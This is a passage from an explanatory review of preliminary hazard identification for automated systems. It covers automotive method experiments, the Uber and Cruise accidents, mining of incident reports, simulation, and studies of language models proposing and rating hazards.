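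Two experiments on an electronic steering column lock come closer to the preliminary stage. *Assessment of Hazard Identification Methods for the Automotive Domain* (2006), also by Törner, Johannessen and Öhman, compared an adapted functional failure analysis with a method from the European Space Agency. Analysts using the adapted method apply general failure modes to the system's functions, while those using the agency's method start from a list of generic low-level hazards. The adapted method was significantly quicker and easier to use, and the researchers recommend it for early development. Its focus on actuators, the parts that act on the outside world, suits a concept team because it requires little knowledge of the design. However, its speed and ease of use don't establish that it finds more hazards, and it was the researchers' own method, as *On Hazard Identification in the Automotive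 Domain* (Törner, 2006) shows.

Beckers, Holling and colleagues (2016), in *A Structured Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment Method for Automotive Systems*, had eight master's students who also worked part-time in the car industry analyze the same kind of lock. The students first worked alone, using a template based on ISO 26262. In the hazard identification step, they filled in 84 percent of the fields correctly on average, though one student got only two of the eight fields right. The students then discussed their results in two groups of four, and the score rose to 94 percent.

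This is limited evidence for teamwork because the groups discussed only the most severe hazard. With two groups and eight fields, 94 percent means 15 correct answers out of 16, and one more mistake would have lowered it to 88. The researchers also marked the answers mainly against results from their own earlier analysis. The study shows that discussion can correct errors in describing a hazard, but not that it can find hazards no member had thought of.

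Student experiments are useful for comparing methods under equal conditions and for checking whether beginners can follow the instructions. A company can't use them to estimate what share of hazards its own engineers will find, because experienced people may use a method differently and know of accidents that students don't. Small samples also leave the size of any method's advantage uncertain. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 participants but only nine group reports, three for each technique, so one unusually good group could have changed its technique's average considerably. None of these experiments involved a learned component.

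### The accidents in Tempe and San Francisco

Two accidents involving automated cars provide a rough check on what a preliminary list could have contained. This check is easier than a real analysis because anyone who knows the outcome can write a suitable entry. A more informative test is whether the team would also have considered the scenario that led to the accident.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but did not correctly predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also delayed emergency braking by one second to reduce the effect of false alarms. The safety driver, who should have intervened, was looking at a phone.

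Almost any preliminary list would have included "the car doesn't slow down for a person in its path". It is one of the six basic deviations that Graubohm and colleagues use, and Uber had put a safety driver in the car to deal with such failures. A person crossing between crosswalks at night was within the physical operating domain, because Uber was testing on that road at night and people cross roads between crosswalks. But the designers' assumptions about how pedestrians behave didn't cover it. A team that described only crossings at crosswalks would have listed the right hazard but missed the conditions in which it occurred.

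The inattentive driver was a second foreseeable hazard. Uber had reduced the crew from two to one, and the investigators criticised the company's safety risk assessment and supervision of the drivers. An analysis limited to the software would have missed this hazard, but an STPA team that included the driver and the managers in its control diagram would have had to consider what would happen if the driver didn't brake.

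In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated for Cruise, and the engineering firm Exponent did the technical analysis. According to Exponent, the taxi had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of staying where it was.

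The system-level hazard is that the car moves while a person is underneath it. A team would be much less likely to list this hazard, because analysts usually treat a collision as the end of a scenario. The decision table for a robot in the York guidance, for example, stops at "collision" in its outcome column. A team that continued past the collision would reach the function "pull over after a collision". If the team then used STPA to ask when providing that action is dangerous, it would come fairly directly to the case of a person trapped under the car.

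The streets, the traffic and the pedestrian were all within the taxi's operating domain, but few teams would have predicted that another car would throw someone into its path. A team could still have listed the hazard of a person ending up under the taxi, because that can happen after many kinds of collision. That entry would have led to a requirement that the taxi must not move off until it has established that nobody is underneath, however its software has classified the impact.

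## What can data add before the system exists?

The antibiotics teams overlooked omitted doses, the type of failure reported most often in their own hospitals' incident records. A team that reads old records before it starts can avoid some oversights like this. But a new system has no records of its own, so analysts have to use those of older or similar systems and work out which parts still apply.

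### From an old report to a new candidate

NASA's page on a text-mining tool, *Manager for Intelligent Knowledge Access (MIKA)*, includes a short report about a drone that suddenly descended without a command during a reconnaissance flight. The pilot took no action but watched the instruments until the drone was stable again.

Suppose a company is planning a drone that will deliver medicines without a pilot, and its analysts have an incident report on an older drone. They remove the details specific to the older drone, such as its mission and altitude, which leaves "the aircraft descends without a command". This hazard applies to the new drone because it also has to hold its height. The surroundings may be more dangerous this time, because the delivery route crosses a town. The analysts log the hazard as a candidate and cite the old report as its source. They can also take a function from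 the report, because somebody was watching the older drone's instruments and the new service will need something to do the same.

There are far too many reports to read this way. Since 1976, NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. It held more than 860,000 reports by December 2009 and was receiving about 4,000 a month (Han, Zhai and colleagues, 2011, *Scalable Text Data Mining for Improving Aviation Safety*).

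### NASA's three steps

Mbaye and colleagues, who criticised ordinary functional hazard assessment for novel aircraft, propose a computational version with three steps:

1. Capture knowledge from records. Software searches incident reports, lessons learned and operating data, and an analyst decides which results are relevant.
2. Model the functions. The team describes in a formal language what the system does and how its functions affect each other, the operators and the surroundings.
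3. Simulate hazardous scenarios. The team introduces faults, bad weather or other disturbances into the model and observes what the system does.

When the design changes or new operating data arrive, the team updates the model and runs the scenarios again. The method is still a concept, and the evidence so far concerns its individual steps. NASA has tools for these steps, but they need further development and integration, according to the conference slides *Towards Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)* (Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, 2025).

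### Mining reports with MIKA

MIKA, NASA's tool for the first step, sorts and searches free text. To sort reports, it converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups reports with similar numbers, and lists the words typical of each group. To search, it converts a question in the same way and returns the reports with the closest numbers. This makes it less likely than a keyword search to return reports about building security when the question is about cybersecurity.

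Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, used MIKA on US aviation investigations and on US and European rail investigations:

| Stage | Aviation | Rail |
|---|---|---|
| Reports downloaded | 6,501 | 3,867 |
| Reports with a usable description of the cause | 3,826 | 2,979 |
| Topics found by the software | 260 | 208 |
| Topics that the researchers linked to human error | 83 | 42 |
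| Themes after merging similar topics | 25 | 20 |
| Human errors after searching for details | 14 | 9 |

The researchers had to interpret the topics that the software formed. They took one topic, which contained words such as "disorientation" and "instrument meteorological conditions", to mean that a pilot had lost orientation in poor weather. They discarded another, which contained words such as "wet", "grass" and "turf", because it was too poor to use. They then wrote up to three search questions for each theme and read the five closest reports.

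Two of the study's choices would be risky in preliminary hazard identification. A topic had to appear in at least three reports, so a hazard that only one or two people had reported couldn't form a topic of its own. The study also excluded accidents with purely external causes, such as bird strikes and pedestrians on level crossings. Excluding them made sense in a study of human error, but a team planning a pilotless aircraft or a driverless train would want to keep them.

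Andrade and Walsh (2022), in *What Went Wrong*, studied drones used at wildfires through reports from SAFECOM, a US reporting system for firefighting flights and other specialised aviation. Only 180 of its 21,503 reports from 1994 to 2021 concerned these drones. The researchers trained a language model to mark the words that described each failure, its cause, its effect, existing protections and recommendations. They then grouped the reports by hand into 24 failure modes, including drained batteries, lost GPS signals and propeller arms that came loose.

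The model marked the text poorly, with an F1 score of 0.33, where 1 means it marked all the right words and no others. It found only 19 percent of the words describing causes. But the two researchers scored only 0.59 when they compared their markings, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as a cause and what counts as a failure. A current language model would probably do much better than theirs, which was based on a 2018 design, but it would not remove that disagreement.

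### From piloted to pilotless flight

Few records exist for pilotless aircraft, so Mbaye and colleagues suggest using records from piloted aircraft. They argue that a pilot and an autonomous system both have to operate the aircraft, so the ways pilots have failed can suggest how the new system might fail. For example, many accident reports describe pilots who didn't keep to the proper glide path on approach. An aircraft that sinks below its glide path is in danger whoever or whatever is flying it, so "the aircraft descends below the glide path" belongs on the new system's list of hazards.

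The causes are less likely to carry over. Irshad and Walsh found that intoxication was one reason pilots raised the wing to too steep an angle to the airflow, which can make an aircraft stall. Intoxication doesn't apply to software, but software can also command too steep an angle, so the analyst should keep the hazard from such reports and discard only the cause.

Irshad and Walsh also found some evidence that lessons transfer between fields. They identified three errors common to aviation and rail, and judged that four of the six other rail errors could also hold lessons for aviation. Poor railway signalling, for instance, corresponds to bad information from air traffic control. Only three of the 11 remaining aviation errors applied to rail.

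This is weak support for using pilots' errors to predict those of learned systems. Both sets of reports describe people, and the researchers expected errors to transfer because human minds work in much the same way in a cockpit and a train cab. A neural network that steers an aircraft works differently, so it may fail in situations that pilots find easy.

The wildfire reports include hazards that an analyst would not have identified from piloted flight. Drones lost contact with their ground control stations, and operators lost sight of their drones. A pilot on board doesn't need a radio link to control the aircraft.

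Accident reports also contain little about what pilots do well. If a pilot sees a vehicle on the runway and climbs away in time, there may be no report, so the records won't show that pilots perform this unwritten task. Mbaye and colleagues suggest that designers also search existing data for ways people already cope with trouble.

### Simulating functions before there is a design

Searching old reports finds only events that somebody recorded, but analysts can use simulation to try faults that have never happened. They can do this early because, as *Defining a Modelling Language to Support Functional Hazard Assessment* (Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad, 2024) points out, a function often has behaviour that analysts can model before anyone chooses the components. The function "slow the aircraft", for example, reduces the aircraft's speed whether the designers use wheel brakes or reverse thrust.

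Analysts who draw such models may mix up functions, tasks and physical parts, so Hulse and colleagues developed a modelling language that keeps the three separate. *The Functional Reasoning Design Language (FRDL)* (Hulse, Mbaye and Irshad, 2025) reports that the language helped them identify hazard causes and effects on a rover better than a traditional procedure did. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the language's own developers and covers only one system.

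In *Synthetic Fault Mode Generation for Resilience Analysis and Failure Mechanism Discovery*, Hulse and Irshad (2022) simulated a rover that follows a line on the ground round a bend. They used NASA's *fmdtools*, a software package for simulating hazardous scenarios in models built from functions. The rover model covered functions such as power, perception and drive, but they introduced faults only in the drive. They varied the share of power that becomes forward motion, the drift from the intended heading, and friction. Each fault began while the rover was turning.

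They compared three ways of choosing the faults, and grouped the results by where the rover ended up:

| Choice of faults | Faults simulated | Groups of outcomes reached | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed by hand | 5 | 43% | 0.24 seconds |
| Combinations of a few chosen values | 35 | 71% | 0.96 seconds |
| Combinations across the full ranges | 1,099 | 100% | 35.1 seconds |

Only the third method revealed that the rover could turn round and follow the line the wrong way. Someone who had seen only the hand-listed faults might require the rover to stop when it strays too far from the line, but a rover following the line the wrong way would never trigger that rule. Hulse and Irshad suggest comparing the rover's position with where it should be at each moment.

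The 100 percent is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers formed the groups from the combined results, nearly all of which came from the third method. It isn't the share of all possible hazards. A HAZOP team could also have found the backward journey quickly by applying the guideword "reverse" to the function "follow the line to the goal". The simulation adds evidence that a fault in the drive alone can produce this behaviour. The fault depends on a precise amount of drift, which a team would be unlikely to guess.

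Simulating a learned component is harder because a concept team has no equations for its errors. The team could instead put wrong outputs into the simulation, for example by making the perception function place the line half a metre too far to the left. This would show how the rest of the system responds, but not how often the error will occur or in what conditions. Mbaye and colleagues also warn that simulations take considerable effort to build and check, and still reflect the analyst's assumptions.

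### Recombining old reports with HaGen

*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, August 2026) describes HaGen (Hazards Generator), a tool that uses old reports to generate new scenarios. The user names an outcome, such as a declared emergency, and can add conditions. A language model then lists contributing factors, such as the weather and the flight phase, and writes a short account of how they led to the outcome. HaGen also links to the most similar real reports from ASRS, so an analyst can check the scenario against them.

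The tool is meant for hazards that arise in operation from combinations of weather, air traffic control, equipment and people. Mascia and colleagues present it as a complement to functional hazard assessment and leave severity ratings to analysts. They use "novel" to describe a plausible combination that nobody has listed before, not a previously unknown kind of failure.

Each scenario has a plausibility score, which measures how many of its combinations of causes have a precedent. Let *p* be the number of causes, and let δₖ be the number of combinations of *k* causes that have occurred at least once with the same outcome. C(p, k) is the number of possible combinations of that size. The score is

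π = δ₁/C(p, 1) + δ₂/C(p, 2) + … + δₚ/C(p, p)

Suppose the causes are icing and darkness. Past reports link the outcome to icing and to icing with darkness, but not to darkness alone. One of the two single causes has a precedent, and so does the only pair, so the score is 1/2 + 1/1 = 1.5. This is the paper's example, with named causes in place of letters.

The paper also prints a second form of the formula as if it were equal to the first:

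π = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₚ)/(2ᵖ − 1)

For the same example this gives 2/3, or about 0.67. The example follows the first form, in which the highest possible score equals the number of causes, so scores aren't comparable between scenarios with different numbers of causes. The score of 1.5 also makes sense only if a report counts as a precedent for darkness when it lists no other cause. Otherwise the score would be 2, because any report that contains icing, darkness and the outcome would also count as a precedent for darkness.

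The score doesn't measure probability, because a combination that occurred once counts as much as one that occurred a thousand times.

### How well HaGen performed

The researchers drew 10,000 ASRS reports at random, removed those without an outcome, and set aside 1,993 for testing. They tried three small language models, each with and without fine-tuning (extra training on 1,000 reports), and with and without three real reports as examples in the prompt. Each of these 12 configurations produced 200 scenarios, 20 for each of ten outcomes.

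A scenario counted as valid if it had the right format, used permitted values and led to the requested outcome. On average, 38 percent were valid without examples and 58 percent with them, a relative gain of 52 percent. Most of this gain came from the fine-tuned models, which often wrote about the wrong outcome. Without fine-tuning, examples raised the average only from 70 to about 74 percent. For Llama, the best of the three models, examples lowered the share of valid scenarios from 96 to 87 percent.

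The researchers nevertheless chose Llama with examples, because its scenarios were closer to real reports. They measured the distance between two lists of factors as the share of their combined factors that appear on only one list. The average distance from a scenario to the nearest test report was 0.54 with examples and 0.80 without. On this measure, HaGen did about as well as six methods that generate only lists of factors, and all seven did better than random choice.

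A second version, HaGen⁺, uses one of those methods to choose the factors and uses the language model only to write the account. The method searches for combinations with high plausibility scores that differ at least slightly from every past event. This eliminated invalid lists and reduced the standard deviation of the accounts' realism scores from 0.12 to 0.02. The smaller spread makes the tool more predictable, but it doesn't mean the scenarios are more realistic, and a team searching for unfamiliar hazards might want more variety.

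### Is similarity to past reports a good test?

Mascia and colleagues call their test conservative because a scenario unlike any past report may still be realistic. But the test can also score a tool too highly. A tool that copied old reports word for word would probably do very well without giving the analysts anything new. This is a concern here because the examples in the prompt came from the same database as the test reports. The lower distance may mean that Llama had learned what plausible events look like, or that it had reused details from the examples.

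The test is even less suitable for a new kind of system. Two of the ten outcomes in the study, the flight crew taking evasive action and the flight crew diverting, can't happen on an aircraft without a crew. A scenario in which a drone loses contact with its ground station would look unrealistic beside reports from airliners, although this has happened at wildfires. Similarity can help analysts notice nonsense, but they shouldn't use it to rank or delete candidates.

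A better test would use records from before and after a new system appeared. SAFECOM has reports going back to 1994, long before drones were common at wildfires. Researchers could give a tool only the older reports, have it list the hazards of a firefighting drone, and count how many of the 24 failure modes in the drone reports are on the list. Expert review would also help, as Mascia and colleagues acknowledge.

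### Records from the road

Teams planning automated vehicles can draw on three main kinds of road data. Police crash reports cover large numbers of crashes, but officers usually write them from what people remember. Reports of crashes involving automated vehicles describe vehicles more like the planned one, but they cover far fewer events and the vehicles differ between companies. In 2021, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, ordered companies to submit these reports. In naturalistic driving studies, researchers fit volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and record ordinary journeys, including near misses and the distance driven.

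In 2007, NHTSA researchers sorted police-reported crashes into 37 pre-crash scenarios, such as a driver running a red light or approaching a stopped vehicle. A concept team can go through such a list, decide what the automated car should do in each scenario, and apply guidewords to find deviations from that behavior.

The scenarios describe how human drivers crash, so an automated car may appear in a different role. If it brakes for an object that isn't there, it becomes the stopped vehicle that someone else hits. A pre-crash scenario also ends at the impact, so the list wouldn't lead a team to consider what the car does afterward, as when a Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and then dragged her.

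### What the records leave out

Voluntary systems such as ASRS contain mostly hazards that occurred and that people noticed and survived. Catastrophes are under-represented, according to Mascia and colleagues. A team therefore can't reject a candidate hazard just because no report mentions it. Official investigations have gaps too. About 41 percent of the aviation records that Irshad and Walsh downloaded had no description of the probable cause. Removing the pilot may make reporting worse, since nobody on board would notice and report a strange manoeuvre. The designers would have to make the aircraft record such events itself.

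Most incident databases also lack exposure figures, such as the number of flights. Without them, analysts can't tell whether reports rose because flying became more dangerous or because there were more flights. Andrade and Walsh based likelihood on the number of reports per year, and rated loose propeller arms 3 on a five-point scale, where 3 means more than one and at most ten reports a year. If a new operator flew the same drones 20 times as often, it could expect more than 20 cases a year. That would raise the rating to at least 4, even though each flight was no more dangerous.

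Many near misses go unrecorded, and those that reach a database can look harmless because nothing was damaged. The most common event in the wildfire reports was a drone, often a hobbyist's, entering airspace where firefighting aircraft were working. Andrade and Walsh gave these intrusions a risk score of only 0.27, compared with 3.0 for loose propeller arms, because they based severity on recorded injuries, damage and hazardous materials. But some of the affected flights were carrying passengers, and a collision could have killed everyone on board. Functional hazard assessment would instead rate the worst credible effect. Analysts should therefore use the records to identify hazards but judge severity themselves.

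Finally, some hazards have no precedent in earlier systems, such as a fleet of robots that all stop at once because they share a model. In other cases, only the cause is new. The runway network's large errors at night could send an aircraft off the runway, which piloted aircraft have done many times, so old records would include the hazard but not this cause. Analysts can prepare for new hazards by marking each function that no earlier system performed, or that many copies of one model will now perform together, and examining those functions with guidewords even if the search of the records found nothing.

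## Can language models propose the hazards?

HaGen builds its scenarios from patterns in old flight reports. A team can also describe a planned system to a general-purpose language model and have it work through the steps of a hazard analysis. The model can produce hundreds of candidate hazards in minutes, but people still have to decide which ones are right. Experiments in related fields suggest that people should write their own list before they see the model's.

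### From a description to a list

The quickest way to use a language model is to describe the system and ask for its hazards. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, considers this unsuitable for safety work because the answers are often inconsistently structured, hard to trace back to the description, and hard to review. Its own tool limits what the language model does, and engineers check the results at fixed points.

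Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose a partly automated form of STPA. Their example is an assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends hiking trails. A user might ask for dog-friendly trails near a certain district, and the assistant looks up trail data and answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of the application and a separate prompt for each step:

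| Step | What the model produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders | 20 groups, from users to local businesses | Chose which groups to analyse |
| Losses | 145 losses | No separate check described |
| Hazards | 1,159 hazards | No separate check described |
| Merging | 50 distinct hazards | Supervised the level of detail |
| Safeguards | 10 to 15 ideas per hazard | Weighed cost and risk, then chose, changed and combined ideas |
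| Unsafe control actions and their causes | Entries from a checklist | Decided whether to revise the safeguards |

Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. A person who spent one minute on each of the 1,159 hazards would need more than 19 hours. Letting the model merge the list before anyone reads it would reduce that time, but merging can hide differences between hazards. For example, one of the 50 merged entries is that the system recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". Sending hikers into sensitive areas endangers plants and animals, while sending them out in hazardous conditions could kill them, so the two need different requirements.

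Hong and colleagues say they wouldn't have anticipated this entry without the analysis. But they left it out of the three hazards they chose to design safeguards for, which were poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. That choice is reasonable for an illustration of the method, but a real team with 50 unranked entries could just as easily pass over the dangerous one. A missing dashboard is also a missing safeguard rather than a hazard. The researchers didn't compare the list with one people had written independently, so the example shows the method's breadth but not how many hazards it misses.

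### What SAFARI tests

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 1,000 cases from a set of 3,000 from the car industry's HARA workshops. Every case in the set concerns the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force nobody requested. The cases differ in the road, weather, visibility, speeds, manoeuvre and other road users. Two safety engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 percent of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

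For each case, a model had to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk, then rate exposure, severity and controllability, which together determine the integrity level. It also wrote a safety goal and estimated how long the car could tolerate the fault.

The model's input already contained the malfunction and the vehicle-level hazard, so the benchmark tests only the work that follows hazard identification. A team doing preliminary hazard identification needs to know whether a model would have proposed unintended acceleration without being given it, and the benchmark can't show that.

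The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, two sizes of Qwen3.5 (397B and 122B), GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Each was given three solved examples and tested twice, once answering directly and once writing out its reasoning first, which gives 18 sets of results. More capable models have appeared since and may do better, but their SAFARI scores don't seem to have been published.

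### Good at naming people, poor at the causal chain

Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared the descriptions with the engineers' own and scored them from 1 to 5, and Wu and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. With direct answers, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.971 for the people at risk, 0.626 for the physical consequences and 0.197 for the causal chain that leads to the event. The other models show a similar gap. In 16 of the 18 sets of results, the score for people at risk was above 0.93, but the best causal-chain score was 0.200, from GPT-5.5. If 1 on the original scale became 0 and 5 became 1, a score of 0.200 is an average of 1.8 out of 5.

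The researchers conclude that models generally describe hazardous events well, but this conclusion is hard to reconcile with the causal-chain score, their measure of that ability.

Part of the gap comes from how much of each answer is already in the input. One input field names the other road user, so a model that reads "pedestrian" has most of the answer to who is at risk. For the causal chain, the model has to include the same relevant circumstances as the engineers. In one example, the engineers wrote that the car generates drive force on a downhill urban road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. It left out the distance, which it had been given. It also left out the slope, but the scenario printed in the paper doesn't mention one, so the model may have lost marks for a detail it couldn't have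 known.

The scoring may also be too severe. With direct answers, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GLM-5.1 and the smaller Qwen model all scored between 0.185 and 0.200. Such different models would be less likely to score so similarly if the scores depended mainly on ability. The researchers compared 180 of the judge's scores with those of certified engineers and found strong correlations. This doesn't rule out severe scoring, because a judge that always gave one point less than the engineers would still correlate with them perfectly.

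The two descriptions in the example are equivalent for a preliminary list because both contain the system-level hazard that the car accelerates without a request and hits the vehicle ahead. The missing distance matters for judging whether the driver could have stopped.

### Rating the hazards

Wu and colleagues measured the ratings with macro-F1. For each possible rating, the F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with how many of the true cases it finds. Macro-F1 is the average over all the ratings, so rare ones count as much as common ones, and a perfect model scores 1. The researchers also wrote a few simple rules for comparison:

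| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Sets of model results that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 of 18 |
| Integrity level | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 of 18 |

The rule for controllability assigns C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and C0 otherwise. This crude rule never assigns C1 or C3, but it did better than most of the models.

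Controllability errors can change the integrity level by two steps. In one case, a car slows from 40 kilometres per hour at a junction while someone crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could probably avoid a collision and chose C1, which gives level B. A model's rating of C3 would raise that to level D. The rating apparently reflected how bad the collision would be, without accounting for the distance available for braking.

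That error wastes effort, but rating a case too low is dangerous. When the models answered directly, they marked 14.9 percent of the cases at levels A to C as QM, meaning that ordinary quality management is enough. When they wrote out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0 percent. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 percent.

A team that looked only at the share of correct answers could miss this. The smaller Qwen model gave the right integrity level in 24 percent of cases when it answered directly and in 53 percent when it wrote out its reasoning, which was the best result. QM is very common in the data, so a model that chooses it more often can be right more often while underrating more of the dangerous cases. Written reasoning did help eight of the nine models estimate how long the car could tolerate the fault.

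Some disagreement between the models and the engineers is expected, since the two competing defence contractors also rated some of the same hazards differently. SAFARI has no scores for engineers who rated the cases from the same input, so it can't show how far the models fall short of people. The results are still a good reason not to let a model close a candidate hazard as QM.

### Errors and new findings

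Researchers have also checked the hazards that models propose. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked an early version of ChatGPT about three increasingly complex versions of a simple system. They found useful information in 64 percent of its answers, according to *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026). In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 percent of the generated scenarios were valid.

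*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Recurring problems include missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, and weak safeguards. Many tests also use public examples, and analyses of these may be in the models' training data. A model that lists the hazards of a well-known infusion pump may be reproducing a published analysis, which it couldn't do for a new kind of robot.

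A team can't tell from the share of valid entries whether any of them are new. *Beyond Automation* (2026), an experiment in software security, gives a better idea of what people gain from using a language model. It compared 20 matched pairs of testers looking for software weaknesses, with one tester in each pair using a model. Testers with a model found an average of 9.4 serious weaknesses, compared with 4.1 for those without. As a group, the testers with a model found 58 weaknesses that the other group missed, but they missed 16 that the other group found, including ten rated high and one rated critical.

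This evidence of breadth is encouraging, but it comes from security testing, which is an easier setting because testers can check a suspected weakness on existing software and discard many false leads. A team planning a robot has only its own judgement to tell real hazards from plausible but mistaken ones.

### The hazards of the analysis tool

A tool that drafts hazard analyses can itself contribute to an accident, for example by citing a safety standard that doesn't exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool for STPA and then applied STPA to tools of this kind. The controllers in their analysis included the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards included a report emailed with unresolved errors, a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and results that nobody can trace to a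 particular model version.

They used these to derive eight principles for running the tool, such as logging every request to the model. Another 21 principles govern the content of the analysis, and the researchers linked every principle to the part of the program that enforces it. For instance, if the automatic checks find errors, the tool won't produce a PDF or send an email unless an engineer records a reason for overriding the block.

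The tool also prevents the model from skipping parts of the method. The model proposes the controllers and their control actions, and ordinary software then creates four empty slots for each action, one for each way the action could be unsafe. The model must fill every slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies.

The table is therefore complete only for the controllers and actions that the model proposed. If the model omits a delivery robot's remote operator, the table has no slots for that operator. The results also vary widely between models. Across an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing, the tool averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system with GPT-4o and 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. With DeepSeek-V3, eight answers were cut off, and the tool recorded them as "not applicable". The log shows the cutoffs, but someone who read only the table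 could take these entries as judgements that no danger exists.

To test the principles, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests meant to provoke mistakes, such as invented citations, and graded the answers from 0 to 2. Adding the 21 content principles to the prompt raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 and the share of fully safe answers from 10 to 80 percent. General instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

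The evidence that a model can find the tool's own hazards is weaker. Four models analysed the tool, all with its eight operating principles in the prompt. A keyword search found all eight principles in the results from Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4, but only three in those from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In another run without any principles in the prompt, the two GPT models matched six. The researchers also report that stronger instructions appeared to reveal more of these hazards in an earlier test, but that this effect disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions. The checks built into the program are therefore a better reason to trust the tool than its analysis of itself.

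### How a draft affects its reviewers

Automatic checks can catch an invented standard or an empty slot, but not a hazard that reviewers missed because they were working from the draft. Siddique describes four ways a draft can lead to such omissions. Its categories influence what reviewers regard as a hazard. Reviewers spend their time checking its entries instead of looking for missing ones. They doubt their own ideas if the draft doesn't include them. And managers may shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes to produce. For a robot that cares for elderly people at home, a draft about collisions and mechanical failures could distract reviewers from how someone with dementia might react to the robot.

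Siddique illustrates the combined effect with a calculation. Suppose an analyst working alone finds 85 percent of the hazards and a model finds 65 percent. If the analyst reviews the model's draft, four factors reduce the analyst's chance of finding each hazard that the model missed:

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.68

Together they would find 68 percent, fewer than the analyst alone. Other ways of working give different results:

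| Way of working | Share of hazards found in the example |
|---|---|
| The model writes a draft and one person reviews it | 68% |
| One person does the analysis and the model only formats and cross-references it | 84% |
| One person works without a model | 85% |
| Three people and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| One person does the analysis, then asks the model what is missing | 90% |

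These percentages come from assumed values, not measurements. The factor of 0.3 has the largest effect. It assumes that a reviewer who spends 70 percent of the time checking the draft will find only 30 percent as many new hazards. Reviewers may do better than that if they find many hazards early in a session. The model contributes almost nothing to the result for three people. If the shared blind spots stayed the same, Siddique's formula would give 87.8 percent without the model and 87.9 percent with it.

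Experiments support having people work before they see the model's output more strongly than they support the exact figures. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers looked for faults that researchers had planted in software. ChatGPT's reviews missed more than half of the faults on average. Developers who started with these reviews found barely any of the faults ChatGPT had missed, and no more faults in total than developers who worked without them. The paper suggests showing the automated review only after people have submitted their own.

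Making a judgement before seeing a model's suggestion doesn't fully protect people from being misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue and then saw advice from an AI system. They abandoned their first judgement for the system's in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and giving up a correct answer in 38. A hazard log offers some protection against this, because the analyst's original entries stay in it.

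A shared draft also makes a team's list look more complete than it is. In the earlier capture-recapture example, two teams found 40 and 30 hazards with 20 in common, which gave an estimated total of 60. If both had started from the same generated draft and had 28 in common, the estimate would fall to 40 × 30 / 28, or about 43. The teams would have found only 42 different hazards instead of 50, yet just one would appear to be missing. Using several models doesn't fully fix this if they were trained on similar texts and have the same gaps.

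### Teams without safety engineers

Hong and colleagues want to help developers who do no hazard analysis because it takes too long and requires expertise they lack. Without a generated list of hazards, these developers may have no list at all, so even an incomplete one could help. But they are less able than safety engineers to recognise a wrong entry.

*The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026) gives some idea of how often people keep a language model's mistakes. In the experiment, 127 undergraduates drew diagrams of the main concepts in a software project, and some of them received a generated draft. The drafts made their diagrams more complete in simple projects. But on average, students who received a draft kept 67 percent of its incorrect concepts and 85 percent of its correct ones. The task didn't involve hazards, and working developers may be more critical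 than students.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that untrained developers may produce a more superficial analysis, and suggest using safety experts selectively so that the experts can support more projects. If an expert has time for only part of the work, the SAFARI results suggest starting with the ratings, especially for hazards the model marked QM. A hazard that the team wrongly accepts as QM may get no further safety analysis, while a duplicate or badly worded one will probably get attention later.

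## What happens to the candidate hazards once there is a model?

A candidate hazard makes the finished system safer only if someone turns it into a requirement that engineers can test. For example, an analyst can identify the hazard "the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian in its path" by asking how a car's outward behaviour might go wrong. That description doesn't include a camera or a neural network, so engineers can't yet train or test a network against it.

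### From a hazard to a requirement on the model

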